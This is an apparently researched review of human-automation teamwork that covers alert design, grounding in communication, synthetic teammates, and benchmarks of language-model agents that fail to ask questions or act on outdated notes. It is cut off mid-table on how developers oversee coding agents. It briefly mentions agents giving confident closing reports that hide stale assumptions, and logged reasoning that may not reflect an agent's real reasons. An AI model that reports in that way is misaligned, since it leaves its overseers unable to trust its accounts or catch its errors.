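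The model's predictions for six conditions correlated at 0.73 with the actual miss rates, and all were within 14 percentage points of them. That is encouraging, but six conditions are few, and the researchers had to choose settings to represent studies that differed in many ways. The only basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it fitted earlier data.

Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that salience alone doesn't guarantee that people will notice an alert, because the task and the surrounding display also matter. For example, a flashing symbol stands out less on a screen where five others are flashing. Making alerts more conspicuous, the usual response when people miss them, may therefore not be enough.

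### Wrong cues, highlighting and filtering

Some alerts also show the operator where to look. This saves time when the cue is right, but it can draw attention away from something more important. Michelle Yeh, Wickens and Jacob Seagull found both effects in 1999 in experiments with see-through helmet displays. Participants searched a landscape for military targets, and the display marked some of them. The marks helped people find the targets they expected, but made them more likely to overlook unexpected ones elsewhere in the scene.

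A cue can also be wrong. A more recent search experiment used augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to the user's view. Some cues showed where a target was with an arrow or a small map, and others showed what it looked like with an icon. The location cues worked better overall. But when the software made a mistake, people were more likely to follow the most effective cue without properly examining the images.

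Even an accurate display can hold people's attention so strongly that they miss events elsewhere. In the simulator studies, some pilots flew with a "highway in the sky", a picture of the planned route as a tunnel through the air. They missed 55 percent of completely unexpected events outside the window, while pilots without it missed 33 percent.

Highlighting is safer than filtering because everything else stays on the screen. Suppose the software correctly identifies 95 percent of dangerous aircraft. If it hides the rest of the traffic, the operator has no way to find the other 5 percent. If it highlights its selection instead, and the operator notices half of the dangerous aircraft it failed to highlight, the team misses only 2.5 percent. The advantage disappears if the operator stops looking at anything without a highlight.

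Dimming less important symbols on a display can reduce clutter without hiding anything. Mark St. John and colleagues tested this in 2005 with 27 experienced US Navy personnel who monitored a crowded airspace in a simulator. Software dimmed the symbols of aircraft it rated as less threatening. Participants responded 25 percent faster to threatening aircraft, and the dimming hardly changed which aircraft they judged to be threats. They did not fully trust the software and spot-checked the dimmed symbols, which they could not have done if the software had removed them.

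### Graded alerts

Grading alerts by how likely they are to be true can make a low threshold more tolerable. A likelihood alert might display "possible conflict" when the evidence is weak and "conflict" when it is strong. This differs from grading by urgency, which Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended for air traffic control. Under their scheme, an alert would become more obvious as the aircraft got closer.

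Researchers in Berlin tested likelihood alerts with 60 people who ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while software inspected its products. For half of the participants, the software gave the same alarm for every suspect container. For the other half, it gave an alarm when the evidence was strong and a warning when the evidence was weaker. The alarms in this second group were right 88 percent of the time. Some people in each group could open a picture of the container to check it.

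| Signal | No way to check: obeyed | Able to check: obeyed at once | Able to check: checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | about 70% | 1% | 92% |
| Graded system, alarm | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| Graded system, warning | 31% | 1% | 92% |

People with graded alerts did better at the ordering task whether or not they could check the alerts, presumably because they spent less time on doubtful ones. They also made fewer wrong decisions about containers when they couldn't check, but both groups made equally few when they could. Being able to check improved accuracy more than grading did, and it led people to verify most of the alarms they would otherwise have ignored. Checking took little effort here and always gave the right answer, which is seldom the case in a real plant.

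A later Berlin experiment found that a simpler remedy, raising the threshold of an ordinary alarm, can work even better. It compared three-level and four-level alerts with ordinary alarms set at a low and a higher threshold, and participants had no way to check the alerts. The higher-threshold alarm was right 69 percent of the time, and the low-threshold alarm 43 percent. People obeyed the higher-threshold alarm so consistently that they missed fewer faults than people using any of the other systems, even though the alarm itself missed more. The four-level system led to better decisions than the low-threshold alarm, but the three-level system was not significantly better.

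This is strong evidence that a designer should consider how people will respond to a threshold as well as what the software will catch. It doesn't justify high thresholds everywhere, because 30 percent of the containers were faulty. In the earlier example, hazards were much rarer, at one in 1,000, and the system had to miss about a fifth of them for even half of its alerts to be true.

Evidence from other tasks is less favorable to grading. Colcombe found that likelihood alerts in a cockpit did not offset the harm from a lower threshold. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a sensitive aid displayed its level of certainty each time, but people still used it poorly and worked with it much less efficiently than pairs of people work with each other. Grading seems to help most when each level suggests a different action, such as obeying an alarm but checking a warning.

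### Reasons, alarm floods and timing

An alert can also state what is wrong. "Helicopter, ahead and left, 60 seconds" lets the drone's operator skip the search that a plain tone would require. In tests of such "semantic" alerts, air traffic controllers responded significantly faster to conflict alerts and to warnings about restricted airspace. The researchers suggest that these alerts could also narrow the gap between novices and experienced controllers. Faster responses help only if the alert is right, but stating the problem also gives the operator something to check.

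Giving the reason for each alert helps less when alerts arrive faster than anyone can read them. Process engineers call this an alarm flood, and a common rule of thumb is a limit of ten new alarms per operator in ten minutes. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms.

When many alarms sound at once, most are consequences of a few faults, so software can group them. If a drone loses its satellite signal, it might also report an uncertain position, an invalid route, an unreliable wind estimate and a missing landing time. A grouped display would show "satellite signal lost" with the other four underneath. This reduces five alarms to one, but a trial should measure whether operators actually find the fault sooner. Grouping can also hide a separate fault. If the wind sensor has failed too, its alarm may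 be grouped with those caused by the lost signal. Operators should therefore be able to open the group, and the software should keep any alarm it can't link to the main fault outside it.

The FAA study proposed a similar safeguard for alerts that controllers turn off. A suppressed alert would come back if the situation met further criteria. A controller who had already dealt with a conflict would not have to keep getting alerts about it, but would get another if the solution failed.

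Changing only the timing of an alert can make it less disruptive. In 2006, Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan interrupted people working at a computer, either during a task or between tasks. Those interrupted during a task took 3 to 27 percent longer to finish, made twice as many errors and reported 31 to 106 percent more annoyance. The drone's software could therefore wait until the operator has finished a photograph before showing an alert that a memory card is half full.

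The choice between sound and visual alerts matters for the same reason. Colcombe found that sounds drew attention quickly to the alert at the expense of the other task, which suits a warning about a helicopter 60 seconds away but not a message about a memory card. An agent that could estimate whether the operator had noticed a silent message might add a sound only when necessary. An agent can't hold back conflict alerts until a convenient moment, nor takeover requests, which require the operator to resume control within a limited time. Designers can only make these warnings come earlier, which causes more false alarms.

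## How people and agents establish common ground by communicating

Grounding is the exchange by which partners establish that one has understood the other, and it requires both of them to take part. For example, when a drone's software sends its operator an alert about a helicopter, the alert alone doesn't establish that the operator has understood it. The operator has to respond, and the software has to register the response.

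Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one partner says or writes something. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In their account, a person has asked a question only once both phases are complete. The partners aim for understanding that is good enough for their current purpose, a standard called the grounding criterion.

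### A misunderstanding and its repair

Suppose the operator types "Hold at the tower by the road". The power line crosses two roads. The operator means tower 14, but the software selects tower 17. The drone replies that it will reach tower 17 in two minutes and hold there. The operator answers that it should hold at 14, because a repair crew is working under 17. The drone replies that it will hold at 14 and keep clear of 17, and the operator asks for a close-up of the insulators at 14.

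The operator's first message was only a presentation, and the acceptance phase lasted until the request for a close-up. The correction was a separate, small contribution within that phase. The operator did not have to confirm the drone's second reply, because the operator showed it was right by moving on to the next step. People avoid endless acknowledgments in the same way.

The repair was possible because the first reply named the tower. According to Klein and colleagues, the recipient of a message has to attend to it, perceive its contents, understand it and then act on it. Evidence of a later step usually implies the earlier ones, since someone who acts on a message has probably read it, but it is risky to infer later steps from earlier ones.

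| What the operator gets back | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery receipt | The message arrived | The wording, the tower or the action |
| The same words repeated | The software has the right words | The tower or the action |
| "Holding at tower 17 in two minutes" | How the software interpreted the words | The action |
| The drone hovering at tower 17 | What the drone did | Nothing is hidden, but the drone is already above the crew |

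How much evidence of understanding to ask for depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the software misinterprets one instruction in 200, and checking a reply takes the operator four seconds and catches 90 percent of these mistakes. If going to the wrong landing site wastes half an hour, each check saves an average of 1,800 × 0.9 / 200 = 8.1 seconds, which is more than the four seconds it takes. If a wrong zoom setting wastes 20 seconds, a check saves an average of only 0.09 seconds, so the drone should change the zoom without one.

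How people show that they have understood also depends on what is being said. Clark and Brennan cite a study of calls to British directory enquiries, in which callers repeated the telephone number back more than 70 percent of the time. Speakers split long numbers into short installments and wait for confirmation of each. An agent could treat coordinates this way and confirm only the gist of everything else.

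### How the medium changes the cost

The same evidence of understanding takes more effort to give in some media than in others. Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect this effort: whether the partners share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive messages as they are produced, can send at the same time, keep their turns in order, can reread messages, and can revise them before sending. Face-to-face conversation has the first six, and email has only the last two.

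Partners tend to establish common ground in whatever way takes the least combined effort. On the telephone, a listener can say "okay" at the right moment without interrupting. In typed chat, the same word takes several keystrokes and may arrive after the subject has changed, so people acknowledge less. But an operator who has forgotten a tower number can scroll up to find it, which is impossible with speech.

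Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, measured how long text messages waited before the recipient opened them. In their experiment, 20 three-person teams flew a simulated drone. Members of ten teams spoke to each other, and members of the other ten typed. The text messages waited 10.5 seconds on average. The teams that spoke scored higher on every mission, but the difference was not statistically significant. An experiment with ten teams per group could easily miss a moderate effect. Performance improved as the delay got shorter.

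### What partners in a joint activity owe each other

Grounding a single message is part of a larger commitment that Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. This is an agreement, usually unspoken, to work together, give up some short-term goals for the joint activity, and look for and repair any loss of common ground.

They illustrate it with two drivers leaving a party. Bob doesn't know the way home, so he follows Alice. If she has agreed to lead him, she drives more slowly, avoids complicated shortcuts and doesn't run a yellow light that would separate them. If a friend arranged the convoy and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed, he may take her first odd turn as a sign that she is lost and drive off, leaving her to circle back and look for him. Partners may leave a joint activity, but the compact requires them to tell the others. A drone that abandons an inspection and flies home without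 sending a message breaks the compact.

The compact has three practical requirements. Partners must be able to predict each other's actions reasonably well, including how long those actions will take. They must be directable, meaning each can change what the other is doing when conditions change. And they must maintain their common ground, for instance by agreeing on routines beforehand, updating a partner who was busy elsewhere, and watching for signs that their understanding has diverged. Klein and colleagues expect it to diverge constantly, because partners see different data and interpret changes differently.

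In 2004 they thought no machine could fully enter into such a compact. A navigation service could find the shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on which landmarks the traveler already knows. An agent built on a language model can now ask which landmarks those are, but it also has to keep using the answer throughout a long task. They were also concerned that an agent becomes harder for its operator to predict as it adapts to the operator, which still applies to any agent that learns its partner's habits.

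### When each assumes that the other knows

Partners often lose common ground in a pattern that Klein and colleagues call the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One partner wrongly believes that the other knows something. The other doesn't realize they are supposed to know it, so they never ask. The first partner takes the lack of a question as a sign that all is well, and interprets everything the other does next on that assumption.

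This happened on a flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms and arranged a detour with the captain and an air traffic control center. The next center rejected the detour and returned the aircraft to its original route. Its controllers didn't have complete information about the weather there, but the captain assumed they did and accepted the change. The dispatcher, who was handling about 30 other aircraft, considered the matter closed. The storms trapped the aircraft, which circled until it was low on fuel and then flew through them to land.

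Machines can cause the same breakdown. In a simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, pilots programmed the flight computer with a runway and several altitude limits for the approach. Air traffic control then moved them to the parallel runway. When the pilots entered the new runway, the computer deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, two recovered in time, 12 noticed too late to keep the aircraft within the limits, and four never noticed or understood what had happened.

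Repeating the instruction back would not have helped, because the computer had registered the new runway correctly. Klein and colleagues doubt that such confirmations generally prevent this kind of breakdown, since people tend to confirm the points they are already unsure about. They recommend explaining the purpose of a request. In the drone example, mentioning the repair crew gives the software a reason to avoid tower 17 for the rest of the flight, if it can represent the crew on its map. The flight computer needed only to report that it had deleted the altitude limits.

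### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned the theory of joint activity into a method for engineers. The method starts from interdependence, the relationships through which partners manage what each needs from the other. Some needs are hard, meaning the work can't proceed until they are met. For example, the drone can't enter controlled airspace until the operator gets permission. Other needs are soft, so help is optional but would improve the result. The drone can fly without the operator listening for helicopters, but it is safer if the operator does.

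Meeting one need can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the person's lack of sight, but the person now needs a way to control where the dog goes.

The method calls for three things that support such relationships, and *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* (2016) defines each of them in both directions.

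| Requirement | What each partner must do | For the drone and its operator |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Make relevant status and knowledge visible, and interpret the other's signals | The drone reports that it has dropped a route limit, and its software registers whether the operator has acknowledged this |
| Predictability | Act so that the other can plan around it, and take the other's likely actions into account | The drone always climbs before it turns for home, and the operator keeps people away from that path |
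| Directability | Influence the other's actions, and accept such influence | The operator can change the landing site, and the drone can warn against the new one |

A status display covers only part of the first row. To find the rest, designers fill in a table that lists each part of the job, the abilities it requires, who could do it and who could help. They use the table to work out who needs to observe, predict or direct what.

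Johnson and colleagues applied the method in a virtual robotics contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with 26 teams from eight countries. The 2016 paper reports that the table also helped identify problems of common ground between an operator and a humanoid robot in a later contest. A contest can show that a method is usable, but not how much of a team's performance came from the method rather than the engineers' skill.

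### A computer model in the pilot's seat

The most direct tests of a machine as a conversational partner come from the drone simulation that Cooke and colleagues used to compare speech and text. A navigator plans the route, a pilot flies the drone, and a photographer operates the camera. For each target, the navigator should first tell the pilot the speed and altitude limits. The pilot and the photographer then negotiate a speed and altitude, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets.

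The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a synthetic pilot for this task. It ran on ACT-R, a software framework that imitates human memory, vision and other mental processes. It had a vocabulary of 58,000 words but often failed to interpret ordinary typed messages, so the researchers gave its human partners a template to follow.

Thirty teams then flew five missions each. Ten teams had the synthetic pilot, ten had a human novice and ten had an experienced experimenter, who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Teams began each mission with 1,000 points and lost points for alarms, warnings and missed targets.

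| Pilot | Average score | Change during the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced experimenter | 398 | Improved from the first mission to the fourth |
| Synthetic pilot | 293 | Declined from the first mission to the fifth |
| Human novice | 249 | No significant change |

The teams with the experimenter did significantly better than the others, while the synthetic pilot's teams and the novices' teams did not differ significantly (p = 0.18). McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, add that teams with the synthetic pilot processed individual targets less efficiently than teams with a novice. The researchers judged team situation awareness by how teams dealt with unexpected changes. These two groups did equally well on that measure, and the experimenter's teams did better than both.

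The comparison with novices may favor the synthetic pilot more than it appears to. In *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, Bibyk, Blaha and Myers (2021) point out that all 30 teams had to put everything about a target into a single message, because the synthetic pilot couldn't connect information across several. In earlier experiments without this rule, each team tended to settle on its own order for speed, altitude and radius, as in "s 200-500 a 1000-2000 r 5", and left out limits that didn't apply. Teams under the rule varied much less and often spelled out limits that didn't apply. Bibyk and colleagues suggest that the freedom to develop a routine may have improved performance. If so, the rule put the all-human teams at a disadvantage, even though only the synthetic pilot needed it.

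Technical faults in the synthetic pilot also left four missions without a usable score. The researchers replaced the missing scores with statistical estimates, but a team in a real mission would have to deal with the loss of its pilot.

### Volunteered and requested information

Cooke and colleagues distinguish between pushing information, which means volunteering it, and pulling it, which means asking for it. All-human teams normally shift toward pushing with practice, but teams with the synthetic pilot pulled more than they pushed. In another experiment with 20 such teams, members volunteered significantly more updates about their own status as the missions went on. Their questions about each other's status fell from an average of 12.5 in the first mission to 8.3 in the fifth, but this trend was only marginally significant.

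Pulling information is slower than having it volunteered. With the 10.5-second delay in the text experiment, a volunteered fact reaches the pilot after one delay, while a requested fact takes two, or 21 seconds plus typing time. Pulling also works only when someone knows that a fact is missing. The captain on the way to Miami had no reason to ask whether the controllers knew about the storms, so one of the partners would have had to volunteer what they knew.

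An agent without a model of its partner can't time its messages well and can only wait for questions or send everything. The experimenter's script set the timing of messages, which probably helps explain the higher scores. But the experimenter was also a practiced pilot, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better communication.

People's beliefs about their partner may also matter. In the experiment with 20 all-human teams, the researchers told half of the navigators and photographers that their pilot was a computer. These teams performed about as well as the others, and their navigators and photographers liked the pilot better. They also made more suggestions (696 compared with 511), but that difference was not significant overall. Nearly all of them later said they had suspected that the pilot was human, though the question was leading.

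### Interactive team cognition

The laboratory behind these experiments developed the theory of interactive team cognition, according to which a team's thinking consists of its communication and coordination, not its members' knowledge. On this view, researchers should assess a team's awareness by observing who tells whom what, and when, instead of stopping the work to question each person.

One of the laboratory's measures uses the three steps for photographing a target. If I is the time when the navigator gives the information, N the time when the pilot and the photographer negotiate, and F the time of the photographer's feedback, the coordination score is

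κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

Suppose the information arrives at 0 seconds, the negotiation at 60 and the feedback at 90. The score is 90 / 30 = 3. If the information arrives at 50 seconds, the score drops to 40 / 30 ≈ 1.3, and if it arrives after the negotiation, the score is below 1. The researchers track how the score varies from target to target and how it changes after something unexpected happens. Teams that typed coordinated more steadily than teams that spoke but did not perform better, so a steadier pattern is not necessarily a better one.

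Results from the synthetic pilot give the theory some support. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, its individual score averaged 889, compared with 767 for the human pilots. With human partners, it scored lower than the novices. The program had the same flying skills in both settings, so its weakness seems to have been in communicating with people. But the human partners' language was also much less predictable, and trouble interpreting it is arguably a shortcoming of the individual pilot.

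The theory is less convincing as a full account of awareness. If everyone relied on the outdated height of the mast, a record of their communication would still look fine, but questions could reveal the error. The two approaches are more useful together, because questions can show what information is missing and communication records can show why it never arrived.

### When explanations help

The value of communication also depends on how closely the partners' work is linked. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) had 72 people search a simulated disaster site with a virtual robot. The robot was silent with some participants and told others what it was doing. A third version also explained why, and a fourth adapted its messages to their relevance and the time pressure.

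Every participant did two missions with the same version. In one, the person and the robot each had to deliver four victims to their own drop zone. In the other, they had to deliver eight victims to a shared zone, and the robot needed help because it couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell the children apart.

People generally trusted the robot more and found it easier to understand when it communicated, with no evidence of higher workload. Explanations also made people rely on it more. In the shared mission, only the robot that explained itself gave people better situation awareness than the silent one. Awareness was also more closely related to team performance in that mission, which makes sense because a person with separate victims to rescue can largely ignore what the robot is doing.

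The shared mission also reduced trust and performance and increased workload. These effects may not come from interdependence alone, because Verhagen and colleagues also gave the robot fewer abilities in that mission. People might trust a robot less simply because it can't do as much.

### Talking less

Good teams often say little. Klein and colleagues argue that practiced teams coordinate mostly through what the work makes obvious. When a surgeon exposes a structure, for example, everyone at the table can see what comes next. Talking takes time and can interrupt a partner at a bad moment. In the experiment in which Cooke and colleagues told half the teams that their pilot was a computer, teams that sent more messages tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.34). With 20 teams, this correlation could be due to chance, or teams in trouble may have more to discuss.

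But teammates can coordinate silently because they have talked before. Bibyk and colleagues describe a classic task in which one person tells another how to arrange cards with abstract figures on them. At first, the speaker describes one figure at length as someone skating with both arms stretched out. After a few rounds, "the ice skater" is enough. People who overhear the whole conversation but can't take part do worse at arranging the cards. An operator who takes over a drone mid-flight may be in a similar position after reading the log, and should probably be able to ask questions.

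People and agents also have to agree on what silence means. If the drone always reports a change of landing site, the operator can take silence to mean that the site is the same, but only while the radio link works. A small signal every few seconds to confirm the link would let the operator distinguish an unchanged site from a lost connection. A person and an agent who have not worked together before are safer sending a few extra messages. They can drop the routine ones once each has proved predictable.

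### The difficulty of measuring common ground

Some researchers doubt that common ground is precise enough to study. *Reconsidering Common Ground* describes difficulties in applying the model of presentation and acceptance to a recording of abdominal surgery. In a later commentary, Koschmann objects that the model doesn't adequately explain how meaning emerges for each person as an exchange unfolds, and questions whether it is useful for studying mutual awareness at work.

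The available methods mostly measure communication. Baker, Schaefer and Hill (2019), in *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming*, review four kinds: classifying messages by hand, analyzing their content and timing by computer, mapping who communicates with whom, and analyzing voices. With all four, researchers must infer what the partners understood, because a partner can reply "okay" without having picked the right tower.

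Staged tests can fail too. Cooke and colleagues cut communication between team members in some missions to see whether the team would notice and work around the problem. Teams that used text chat mostly didn't notice, because they were used to waiting for replies, so the researchers dropped the measure from that experiment.

These problems limit claims about common ground as a whole, but researchers can still usefully test knowledge of particular facts. A researcher can freeze a simulation and ask the operator which tower the drone is heading for and which tower the drone's software has recorded as the operator's choice. The second question tests whether the operator knows what information the drone has, and the researcher can check the answer against the software's records.

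### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made shared situation awareness a design objective for some AI systems. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, divides human-AI teaming into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps a person reach their own goal under a fixed division of tasks. Only collaboration requires shared situation awareness, because the person and the system pursue a shared goal and can change their strategy and division of tasks as they work.

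The paper's objectives for collaborative systems include giving the system its own representation of the situation and the ability to support awareness it shares with the person. Other objectives cover how the system communicates, such as sharing its diagnosis of a problem and proposing a solution. An inspection drone that follows a programmed line and reports its progress would be cooperating. If it negotiated a new landing site and a new division of work with its operator, it would be collaborating, and its designers would have to meet these stricter objectives.

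The concept paper is guidance and not legally binding. In November 2025, EASA published a draft for comment, with comments due in February 2026, which began the formal process of turning its approach into detailed specifications. A manufacturer that wants to meet the objective will need evidence that the person and the system share the awareness they need. A display that shows both of them the same data doesn't provide that evidence.

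## Keeping common ground with language-model agents over long work

Agents built on language models can work for hours while the person who instructed them does something else. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a trash folder to a bookmark app, then leaves for the afternoon. The agent has noted that the app should empty the trash after seven days, but over lunch the developer's team decides on 30. By the time the developer gets back, the agent has changed dozens of files to suit the old rule, and its closing message is so clear and confident that it doesn't prompt the developer to ask any questions.

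The agent can also lose track of its own decisions. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long job fills the context, the software around the model shortens or drops the older parts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer whose agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Developers therefore store plans, instructions and notes in files the agent can reread. But an instruction such as the seven-day rule stays in the file until someone changes it.

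### Whether language models check their understanding

Early chat models did little of the grounding that people do in conversation. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Omar Shaikh and colleagues had GPT-3.5 take one speaker's turns in conversations between people. On average, the model asked 64 percent fewer follow-up questions and gave 83 percent fewer acknowledgments than the people it replaced. In two of the three sets of conversations, it never asked for clarification.

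*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined logs of real chats and found that users did most of the clarifying and repairing of misunderstandings. The models acknowledged messages too often, and an "of course" after every message is no evidence that the model has understood any particular one.

Newer models can ask useful questions but often don't. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. The agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing facts. The table shows the share of tasks the agents solved in at least one of three attempts and the share of missing facts they asked about.

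| | Database tasks: all facts given | Had to ask | Gaps asked about | Software tasks: all facts given | Had to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

Success falls so steeply partly because an agent that misses a single gap fails the whole task. If the gaps are independent, an agent that asks about 61 percent of them would ask about all four in a task only 0.61⁴ ≈ 14 percent of the time. The share of gaps that agents ask about is therefore a better measure than task success of how well they recognize what they don't know. Training can raise that share. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more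 tasks.

Agents that do ask questions may ask them late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, running 100 sessions with each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The first question came roughly halfway through the work, when the agent might already have based much of what it had done on a wrong guess.

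Agents do better when they are told to ask questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models incomplete requests based on 100 paid freelance jobs and told them to question a simulated client before building anything. They then ran two copies of each agent from the same point. One built the software and the other answered questions about what the client wanted, so testing the agent's understanding could not give the builder hints.

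GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5 percent on the questions and delivering software that passed every test in 67 percent of the jobs. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 6 percent of jobs without contacting the client, 49 percent after asking questions, and 75 percent when it had the full requirements from the start. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the models gave wrong answers about it 3 to 6 percent of the time. A second program checked the simulated client's replies, so real clients would probably be less helpful.

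### A benchmark for common ground

Partners also have to settle on names for things and remember each other's corrections. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle from research on human conversation. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four tiles. The other, the Worker, must recreate it from typed messages, using a set of 24 tiles, many of them similar.

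Forty people each did a practice puzzle and four scored puzzles with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper received snapshots of the Worker's progress. Each puzzle used the same four tiles in a new arrangement, so that pairs could develop shorthand for them. The researchers scored whether the finished pattern matched the target exactly. They also counted words, compared the partners' names for the tiles, and had another model label each message as presenting, clarifying, repairing or accepting something.

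Pairs with the shared view matched the target significantly more often, but neither group improved from puzzle to puzzle. In earlier experiments, people who couldn't see each other's work talked more to make up for it. In this study, pairs used about as many words with or without the shared view, and human Helpers and AI Workers did less clarifying and repairing without it. When one person asked "is that right?", the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight on to the next tile. Another person told the model to rotate a tile, then had to give the same correction in the next puzzle.

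People adapted more than GPT-4.1 did. The model kept repeating full descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", while people shortened theirs and started using the model's tile numbers.

Poelitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models. They did not test pairs of people on the same typed task, so their comparison with human partners relies on older experiments, some of which used speech. The benefit of a shared view seems more likely to carry over to newer models, because partners can correct a visible mistake even when neither thinks to ask about it.

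### How shared understanding drifts

The puzzles took minutes, but in longer work partners can lose a shared understanding they have established. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper from November, describes a four-step cycle in which partners build enough understanding to start, act on it, diverge in their understanding as the work changes, and rebuild it. In the bookmark example, the developer and the agent diverge when the team decides on 30 days. To rebuild their shared understanding, they have to correct the rule and find everything the agent based on the old version.

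The account draws on three settings: a small scientific team that used agents to analyze biological data, a machine-learning research team that planned its work in two-week sprints, and the authors' own shared workspace, called the Assembly.

The scientific team had an agent ask structured questions, one at a time, before any analysis began. Three team members gave different answers to one question, which exposed a disagreement in time to settle it. But the agents' files often didn't include the discussion that settled such differences. Members of the machine-learning team sometimes thought they shared an objective but interpreted it differently, and found this out only at the next meeting. Agents made the problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

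In the Assembly, the breakdown came from outdated goal files. The authors wrote down their goals and specifications, which their agents consulted first, but often didn't update the goal files when their thinking changed in meetings and drafts. Much of the newer reasoning was available because the workspace also held transcripts of 186 meetings, but it was hard to tell what an agent was using.

Lindley and colleagues make eight design proposals. They propose that a system make clear whether a stored goal or plan still holds, who can do and check what, and where people are uncertain or disagree. It should also record the reasons for important decisions, make clarification and feedback part of the work, and help teams maintain their conventions for writing things down. Finally, it should show each person only the status information they need, and prompt partners to rebuild their understanding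 before a step that relies on doubtful information and would be hard to undo. Under the last proposal, the coding agent would confirm the seven-day rule before writing code that permanently deletes bookmarks, but not before choosing an icon.

Nobody has built a system around this framework and measured whether breakdowns become rarer. The two team studies followed four and seven people, and the third case is the authors' own work. The three cases show that drift happens but not how often it does serious harm.

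### Acting on old notes

Controlled tests support one part of this account, that an agent can have current information and still not act on it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant planning the user's commute for the week should then leave out the bicycle. The best of the models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 55.2 percent of the questions correctly.

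A search of the notes for commuting would find the one about the bicycle but might miss the one about the leg. Better search would solve only part of the problem, because agents may not act on what they retrieve. In an experiment in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents' retrieved notes included the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agents acted on it in only 30.

Developers also give coding agents standing instructions in context files, such as AGENTS.md, which typically describe a project and explain how to build and test it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 established programming tasks and 138 new ones from 12 less familiar projects. The agents worked either without a context file or with one that an agent had generated. The new tasks had a third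 condition, in which the agents used a context file from the project's developers.

Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percent on the established tasks and 2 percent on the new ones, while raising costs by 20 and 23 percent. Developers' own files raised success by 2.4 percent and costs by up to 19 percent. None of these changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

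The agents did follow the files. They used a particular installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the cost. But descriptions of the project's layout didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner, presumably because they could find those files on their own. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that an agent couldn't get from the project itself.

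Lindley and colleagues cite this result as a sign that writing down context is not enough for coordination. It supports that claim only indirectly, because the detailed description that came with each new task left little misunderstanding for a file to prevent, and passing tests doesn't show whether the developer got what they wanted. More worryingly, agents that follow written instructions this closely will probably follow outdated ones too.

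### Four points of oversight

In mid-2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom also worked there. The developers oversaw their agents at four points, each giving a different kind of awareness.

| Point | What the developer does | What the developer learns | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance constraints | Sets permissions and writes standing instructions | What the agent is supposed to stay within | What it will do within those limits |
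| Joint planning | Drafts a plan with the agent and splits up the job | How the agent has interpreted the request and what it intends | Whether it will keep to the plan |
| Live monitoring | Watches the log of actions and reasoning | What the agent is doing now | Whether the displayed reasons are the real ones |
| Later review | Reads the changes and runs tests | What the agent has produced | Wrong assumptions that no test covers |

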